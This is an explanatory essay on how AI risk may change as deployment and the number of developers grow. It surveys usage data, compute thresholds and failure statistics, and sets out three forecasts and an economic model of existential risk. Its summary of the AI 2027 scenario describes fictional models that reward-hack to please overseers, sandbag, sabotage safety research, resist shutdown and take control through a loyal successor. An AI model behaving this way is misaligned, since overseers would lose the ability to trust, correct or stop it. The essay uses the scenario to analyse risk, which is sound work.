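# How AI capabilities and risks change as deployment scales and developers multiply

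## What grows, and what is said to follow

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can do many kinds of tasks, from holding a conversation to writing software. Large numbers of people have used them since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. Deployment scale and the number of developers have both grown since then. Deployment scale is how much people and firms use a system, including the number of users, queries, copies running at once and settings in which those copies act. Developers are the public and private organisations that train AI models or substantially modify them.

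Discussions of AI risk often include two claims about this growth. The first is that advanced systems become more capable and less predictable as more people use them and more organisations build them. The second, the staged-risk claim, is that benefits dominate early and serious risks come later. Deployment scale and the number of developers can change independently. One company could serve the whole world with a single model, or a hundred laboratories could each train a model that hardly anyone uses.

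### How developers make and release a model

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of AI development in the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the largest models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

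Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a score rewards or penalises each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. If the score does not fully capture the developer's aim, training can produce a model that earns high scores without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

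A chatbot answers and then waits, whereas an agent is a model combined with software that lets it plan, keep notes, use tools such as a web browser and keep acting with little supervision. OpenAI's "dots" are a current consumer example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar for changes, browse from their own cloud computers and, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts. The user still confirms each payment. In December 2026 OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan.

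Developers also choose how to release a model. With closed weights, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the product. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights greatly benefit research and poorer organisations, but that developers cannot recall them and users can more easily remove their safeguards.

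### How many people use AI

ChatGPT has the longest public series of user counts. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to disclosures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Mediasat reports that more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

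Stark Insider (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025. It also reports that generative AI, which produces text and images, reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The 88 per cent figure includes organisations that use AI very little. The 53 per cent figure can hardly be a share of the world's population, because 1.2 billion users would be only about 15 per cent of it, and Bengio and colleagues think adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

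User counts also miss how much work each user generates. ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to OpenAI figures in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Agents also use far more computing than conversations do. According to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half over roughly the same period. Capacity is only an upper limit on use, but the gap suggests that deployment is growing much faster than the number of people involved.

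### How many organisations build it

The number of developers depends heavily on who counts as one. On a loose definition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the same AI Index, reports that the code-sharing site GitHub hosts 5.6 million AI projects and that uploads to Hugging Face, the main public library of models, have tripled since 2023. Most of these are small.

At the strict end, Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold at which European Union law places extra duties on a model's provider. Twelve organisations made them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection from the United States; ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei from China; Mistral from France; and Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company. Twelve is a minimum, because the list ends in mid-2025 and omits 22 models that might also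 have passed the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

Counting models above a fixed compute threshold exaggerates the crowding, though, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and at least 324 by May 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the last. But it forecasts a nearly flat 14 to 16 models a year when counting only those within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The number of organisations that can build what was recently the best model is rising fast, while the number of frontier developers, those working at or near the best current capability,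 is rising slowly if at all.

Nearly all of these developers are private. Stanford HAI attributes over 90 per cent of 2025's notable models to industry. The public developers include two Swiss federal universities and the country's national supercomputing centre, which together built Apertus, an open-weight language model. Bengio and colleagues list Apertus beside GPT-5 and Claude, and cite its makers as unusually open about their methods. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their biggest systems, so outsiders know less about the most capable models than about many weaker ones.

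### Three meanings of "less predictable"

People who worry that AI is becoming unpredictable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

At the narrowest level, a single answer is unpredictable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Bengio and colleagues list inconsistent outputs among current weaknesses, along with "jagged" ability, where systems that solve olympiad mathematics miscount the objects in a picture. None of this depends on how many people use the model.

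Scale has two opposite effects on the behaviour of a whole deployed population. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer with probability *p* on each use, and that uses are independent of one another. Over *n* uses, the share of bad answers will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 1 per cent, the difference is about 0.01 of a percentage point over a million uses and 0.0003 over a billion, so the operator can forecast the average almost exactly.

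A much rarer failure might occur once in 100 million uses. Over a million uses, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 per cent. Over a billion uses, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, exceeds 99.99 per cent. The model is the same, but its average behaviour is easier to forecast over more uses. Meanwhile, a failure that would probably not occur in a small trial now happens repeatedly, to people who can't be identified in advance.

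The average is steady only if outcomes are independent, and those of copies of one model are not, since the copies share the same weights and often receive the same update on the same day. If the outcomes of any two uses have a correlation of just 0.01, the margin stops shrinking at about one percentage point, as large as the average, however many uses there are. Because of such correlated failure, in which many copies go wrong together from a shared cause, large numbers offer much less reassurance than they otherwise would.

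The widest meaning concerns what systems will be able to do in three or five years, and who will have them. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Some inputs grow steadily. Epoch AI's median projection is that the computing power used for the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. Most of the uncertainty is about which particular abilities more computing power will produce, and these sometimes appear without warning.

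### The staged-risk argument

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises.

1. **Use improves systems.** Developers learn from what users do, retrain their models on it and spend the revenue on larger ones.
2. **Scale exposes rare failures.** A fault too infrequent to show up in testing becomes a regular event across billions of uses.
3. **Systems interact.** As agents multiply, they increasingly meet other agents, and the combination can behave in ways that no developer tested.
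4. **Capabilities spread to less careful hands.** What one cautious developer can do today, many others can do later, some of them with weak safeguards or bad intentions.
5. **Rivals cut safety.** When several developers compete to be first, each has a reason to spend less time on precautions.

The conclusion is that benefits dominate while use is light and developers are few, and that serious risks grow as both increase. This order follows from the premises. Even the first user can get a useful answer, but a one-in-100-million failure is likely to appear only with heavy use, risks from interaction require many agents, and capabilities spread only after the open-weight lag, the delay before open-weight models match closed ones. The argument is hard to test because it predicts few serious failures early on, as does the view that the technology is safe.

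The premises are not equally secure. Wider deployment is almost certain to expose rare failures, provided the failures exist and developers leave them in place. But the feedback described in the first premise also helps developers fix failures, and Bengio and colleagues describe them collecting user reports and updating their systems to do so. Bengio and colleagues also attribute recent gains in ability largely to better post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, neither of which obviously requires many users. The first premise may therefore be true but explain little of the progress.

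Besides open weights, capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and the method can work even when the teacher's weights are closed. The student cannot surpass the teacher, which fits the pattern of a growing number of developers behind a few at the frontier.

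The claims about interaction and rivalry rest more on judgement. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call both accidents among complex systems and race dynamics "risk amplifiers", which make every other kind of risk more likely and more severe. Stanford HAI (2026) put the best American model's lead over its Chinese competitors at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, but a narrow lead alone does not show that any developer is skimping on safety. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, during this competition, and theoretical models of races give different results for the effect of an extra competitor. Grey and Segerie also chart risk rising with capability, from local harm to threats against humanity's survival, but they state that the curves are illustrative and not a forecast.

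### Counting harm

Much of the dispute comes down to which of three numbers moves fastest. Over any period,

expected harm = uses × chance of harm per use × size of harm.

A system used one billion times a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per use and an average harm of $1,000, would cause an expected $1 million of harm a year. If engineers cut the chance of harm to one in ten million while use grew a hundredfold, the expected harm would rise to $10 million a year. A developer who said that each use had become ten times safer and a critic who said that total expected harm had grown tenfold would both be right.

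But this rise in total harm does not show that AI goes from mostly beneficial to mostly risky. If each use also brings a benefit of one cent, total benefit has risen from $10 million to $1 billion, and harm has fallen from a tenth of the benefit to a hundredth. More use by itself multiplies harm and benefit by the same factor, so the staged-risk claim requires harm per use to grow relative to benefit per use.

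The size of harm could grow as AI systems move from giving advice to taking actions. A chatbot's bad advice does damage only if somebody follows it, whereas an agent with access to a bank account can act before anyone has read its plan. The chance of harm could also rise if careless developers gain a larger share of use, even as the typical product improves. Suppose 99 per cent of uses run on a careful developer's system, with a one-in-ten-million chance of harm per use, and 1 per cent run on a careless developer's system, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The careless developer then causes about ten times as much harm as the careful one. Much of that harm may fall on people who chose neither product, which economists call an externality, so the developer and its customers have little reason to take it into account.

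Data on total harm are hard to find. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, after Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models of the year, and found no detectable increase in the share affected. This is some evidence against a fast rise in everyday harm, though three months is a short time and a poll can detect only harms that affect a fair number of households. A rare but very severe failure could account for most of the expected harm for years without appearing in such a survey.

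## Three forecasts of how AI risk unfolds

A survey of everyday harm would miss two possible kinds of catastrophe, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive and accumulative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event that wipes out humanity or permanently curtails its potential. She quotes Toby Ord, who holds the conventional view that every true existential catastrophe takes this form. An accumulative catastrophe occurs when smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social risks, add up until they cross a critical threshold.

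Three forecasts from early 2025 differ on which kind to expect, if either, and on how wide use of AI affects it. In *AI 2027* (2025), the danger arises inside one company, from a system the public has not yet used. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) treats wide use itself as the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect wide use to come slowly and think this slowness protects people.

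### AI 2027: a race inside one company

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals begin three to nine months behind it.

OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. AI 2027 measures the effect with a multiplier, which is the company's rate of algorithmic progress divided by what the rate would be without AI. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

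| Date in the story | Leading system | Multiplier | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | The public, once rivals match its predecessor |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain, until Chinese spies steal it in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 | OpenBrain |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 | OpenBrain; the public gets a cheaper version in July |
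| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 | OpenBrain |

Algorithmic progress speeds up much less than the workforce grows. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times its normal rate, because each extra programmer adds less and other parts of the research become bottlenecks.

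The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains these models. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside the few areas where graders can check the facts, a report that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. Agent-3 learns to try to look good to its overseers, which is a form of reward hacking. Agent-4 develops its own aims, such as gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and sabotages research that might expose it. Safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some of their tasks when they add random noise to its workings. This suggests that it was deliberately doing badly, but the evidence is circumstantial.

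In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. OpenBrain does not release Agent-5 to the public until 2028.

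Wide use therefore plays a small part. OpenBrain improves Agent-2 with data from other models and from workers paid to record themselves doing long tasks. Customers contribute little beyond revenue. Rivals matter much more. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and the cheaper Agent-3 because competitors are catching up, and the argument for continuing with Agent-4 is that a pause could give China the lead.

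In Kasirzadeh's terms, this catastrophe is decisive, since one vote and the few weeks after it settle the outcome. It is also quiet, and someone living through it could easily mistake it for good news, because Agent-5 gains power through lobbying and office politics, the economy booms, and people who lose their jobs are happy with the terms.

A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong somewhere. If it had ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, all ten would happen only about 11 per cent of the time. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work through specific ones even when each is unlikely. Lifland and his co-authors also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster, so a missed date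 is weak evidence against the scenario.

The evidence against the forecast would be stronger if the multiplier stopped rising while models kept getting better at programming. It would also count against the forecast if the models that automate AI research still reasoned in readable, mostly truthful English. By the forecast's own account, this would make hostile aims much easier to notice and would justify a more optimistic forecast.

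### How AI 2027 has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, put progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace it would take 49 months, which gives mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the organisation placed the takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

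The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, the predicted best score for mid-2025 was 85 per cent, and the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, a closer race than in the story.

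The overall grade also depends on how it is averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category; averaging the predictions one by one gives 75 per cent. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need. On this measure, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast's original model but 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research speed scored badly, but one of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about its absolute level, and less about its growth rate.

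During 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's newer data had persuaded him that the task length models can handle was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had previously estimated. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the task length he thought necessary for this milestone from three years of human work to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, this judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

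Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed their method because it was unclear what task length would amount to full automation. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, the remainder would be 1. If that doubled every six months, they would work three times as fast after six months and five times as fast after a year.

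The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which would put reality five months ahead of the story. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the earliest forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave only a 50 per cent chance that one would arrive before 2029.

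The February and November results are compatible because the February graders averaged benchmarks, money and computing power over 2025, whereas the November figure describes one quantity at one company. That quantity is central to the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but the estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration across that range, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.5 times.

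The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These revisions concern speed and provide little evidence on whether a model would acquire hostile aims and hide them, which the catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on.

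### Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their future without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on them. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. A government that treats its citizens badly enough loses their cooperation. AI could remove this source of influence by making people's cooperation unnecessary.

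Firms give AI the tasks it can do more cheaply than people. Wages become a smaller share of income, so producers have less reason to care what wage-earners want. States draw more of their revenue from automated businesses and use AI for administration and security, which leaves them less dependent on their citizens. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which affects how people feel about the other changes. Each change makes the others easier. For instance, rich companies can buy political influence, which makes governments less likely to stop them from replacing workers. Nobody decides to give up human influence, but eventually people have too little left to reverse the process.

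*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models this scenario as a causal chain in which capable AI becomes widely used, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford to live. The paper classes the process as unintentional and involving many AI systems. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after developers release their systems, from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs. Testing each model for dangerous behaviour would miss the problem if every model did what its owner wanted.

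In this forecast, the risk comes from wide use itself, and competition among AI's users drives that use. A company that has a person approve every decision pays for that person's time and waits for the answer, so a rival that drops the check can undercut it. Armies and governments face similar pressure. The number of developers would still matter. A sole developer could refuse to sell systems for some purpose, but if a hundred developers offered similar systems, one that refused would lose the sale without preventing the use.

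This is an accumulative catastrophe. It fits the staged-risk claim well and is just as hard to test, because nothing looks like a disaster until people are already losing influence. Stable employment today is weak evidence against it, since AI cannot yet do most jobs. Better evidence would come from industries or countries where AI did much of the work but wages kept their share of income and governments still responded to voters.

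*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, institutions would still need people for whatever AI could not do. People might also interrupt the process by voting to tax automated firms or reserve certain decisions for humans, since they would keep their votes for some time after their wages began to fall. Kulveit and colleagues agree that prevention is possible, but think it would take a great deal of new research, regulation and international coordination.

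### AI as normal technology: slow diffusion as protection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see AI as a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In their main argument, they distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion happens as people adopt the products and then reorganise their work around them.

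These take very different amounts of time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan emphasises the large gap between models and products, and warns that evaluations of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. Diffusion can take longer still. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind capability where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators can only change so fast.

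Such a delay would leave time for defences. A hospital that tries an AI system on a few hundred patients can find its common faults before thousands of hospitals buy it. The developer can then fix those faults, and regulators and insurers can set conditions for wider use. Until then, staff can reduce the size of any harm by limiting what the system may do without approval. These measures would lower the harm per use before the system was widely used. But a trial of this size would probably miss very rare faults.

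Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about rival developers than Kokotajlo and his co-authors do. They recommend resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from harm, whoever caused it. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few approved developers, which they think would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. In a later 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that there is no capability threshold at which sudden impacts begin. They therefore forecast neither a decisive nor an accumulative catastrophe as the normal course of events.

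Adoption in 2026 only partly fits their view. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show that people try these products quickly. But the 88 per cent of organisations that use AI include light users, so the figure does not show how many have reorganised their work around AI.

Programming has changed faster. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year in September 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, and more than $2.5 billion a year by April 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Yet in a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Programming is also an easy case for diffusion, because code can be tested quickly and needs no regulator's approval. A year of data cannot settle the claim about decades of delay in hospitals or power stations.

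A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the catastrophe in *AI 2027* requires hardly any diffusion. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained it, without persuading a customer or a regulator. Slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research also has bottlenecks. *Could AI slow science?*, another of their 2025 essays, discusses a paradox in which scientists produce more without making correspondingly more progress. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is about right, it is evidence that AI research is already getting past some of those bottlenecks.

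In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but calls it a "non sequitur" to conclude from gradual early impacts that AI is like past technologies. A system could spread slowly for years and still end up able to do things that no earlier technology could. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss one another's work, points out that the case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

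### Where the forecasts disagree

Benchmark scores alone cannot show which of these forecasts is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people with longer timelines may expect the same scores as everyone else but consider those scores a weaker sign of human-level AI. Dated predictions about the world are more useful. For instance, the sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will not be meaningfully improving itself. The three forecasts also imply different answers to several other questions that people can check.

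| What to observe | *AI 2027* | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research inside leading AI companies | Rises severalfold within months | Need not jump | Bottlenecks prevent sudden effects |
| Best models compared with what the public can use | Companies hold back their most capable models for months | Firms and states can buy capable models widely | Models are available long before people use them well |
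| Work and wages | Large losses come mainly after AI has taken control | Wages steadily lose their share of income | Much human work shifts to supervising AI |
| AI in armies, government and other high-stakes settings | Officials hand over authority within months, for fear of a rival | Humans leave one decision after another | Adoption takes decades |
| Early warning signs | Researchers catch models deceiving them or sabotaging safety work | Institutions respond less and less to ordinary people, without one clear alarm | Limited accidents lead to repairs and new rules |

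## Economic models in which risk rises and then falls

Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption protects people, and in the better ending of *AI 2027* a company averts disaster by slowing down. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower technological progress usually makes catastrophe more likely in the long run. Their economic model covers all technology, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. In the model, danger rises at first, as in the staged-risk claim, but later falls as people become rich enough to pay for safety, so a society that develops faster spends fewer years near the peak.

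### Adding up the danger

The model is built on the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over every future year gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year. If it stayed there for 1,000 years, X would be 1 and the chance of survival would be 37 per cent, falling below 1 per cent over 5,000 years.

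Any constant hazard therefore eventually ends in catastrophe, so halting progress would not make the world safe if existing dangers remained. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might drop at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again. Long-term survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough that X stays finite.

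### Why richer societies pay for safety

Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and x the fraction of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if people go on consuming the same fraction. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and put everything extra into safety, x halves, which divides the hazard by four. Overall, the hazard falls by half.

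How much people will give up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if γ = 1, and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

A planner who sets x well keeps giving up consumption until a further 1 per cent would cost as much as the safety it buys. Giving up 1 per cent of consumption, C, has a cost proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by about β per cent, which is worth β × δ × v in the same units, where v is the value of civilisation's future. Setting the two equal gives

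δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ = 1.5, doubling consumption multiplies C^(1−γ) by 0.71. A richer society also values the future more, so v rises. The hazard must therefore fall by at least 29 per cent each time consumption doubles.

In a poor society, giving up even a little consumption for safety isn't worthwhile, so people consume everything they can and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they start to spend on safety and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar rise and fall of pollution as countries get richer.

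The hazard falls fast enough for long-term survival only if γ is greater than 1. At γ = 1, it eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. The simulation uses γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. These results are illustrative, not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the hump easy to see. With these values, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year and takes more than 170 years to halve.

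### A slow path and a fast path

An example shows why speed can help. Suppose technology passes through three stages before the world becomes safe, and each stage lasts 50 years on a slow path and 25 years on a fast one.

| Stage | Hazard per year | Risk added on the slow path | Risk added on the fast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Late | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
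| Total (X) | | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of survival | | 67% | 82% |

The fast path would look riskier than the slow one until year 80. After 50 years, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 14 per cent on the fast path and 5 per cent on the slow one. People who care mainly about themselves and their children could reasonably prefer the slow path, even though it gives humanity a worse chance overall.

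Speed helps much less in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the world were never going to become safe, X would be infinite and the jump would make no difference.

The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their result therefore doesn't cover a race that speeds up AI but not the defences against it.

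### Danger from inventing a technology

In the example, the danger comes from having a technology, which economists call state risk. Inventing something new can also be dangerous, as when OpenBrain trains a stronger model in *AI 2027*. Economists call this transition risk.

If each step carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk. The three stages add 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10 whether they take 75 years or 150. If taking steps in quick succession makes each one more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent the effect of speed on risk with an exponent, ζ, on the speed of progress. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. With ζ = 2, going twice as fast doubles the total, so the slow path's 0.40 becomes 0.80 and the chance of survival drops from 67 to 45 per cent.

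A good planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety. Once this spending begins, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. But the simulated society spends nothing on safety for another 25 years, and until then the limit is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula fits safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, better than it fits cases where every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

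In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This conclusion depends on some risky technology already existing. If all the danger came from new inventions, stopping growth completely would be safest.

### When safety lags or fails

Assuming that a single planner sets safety well is demanding. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think this greatly understates the total effort. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Competition between AI developers could have a similar effect.

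Safety may also depend more on time than on money. Regulators need years to write rules, and researchers need time to understand a new system. If going twice as fast more than doubled the yearly hazard at each stage, the fast path in the example would be riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme case in which the hazard is technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), a safety factor that improves only with time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

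The business newsletter 2PM (2026) read the paper as an argument against slowing down and wrote that risk "is outrun". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies. In their model, faster growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

The safety effort also has to be effective enough. If β were no greater than α, people could not keep lowering the hazard without eventually giving up almost all their consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers two other formulas, neither of which makes the hazard rise and then fall. In one, the hazard rises with consumption without limit, and in the other it rises towards a ceiling.

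In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) examines how much depends on the productivity of safety research. The paper takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that going at full speed from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent.

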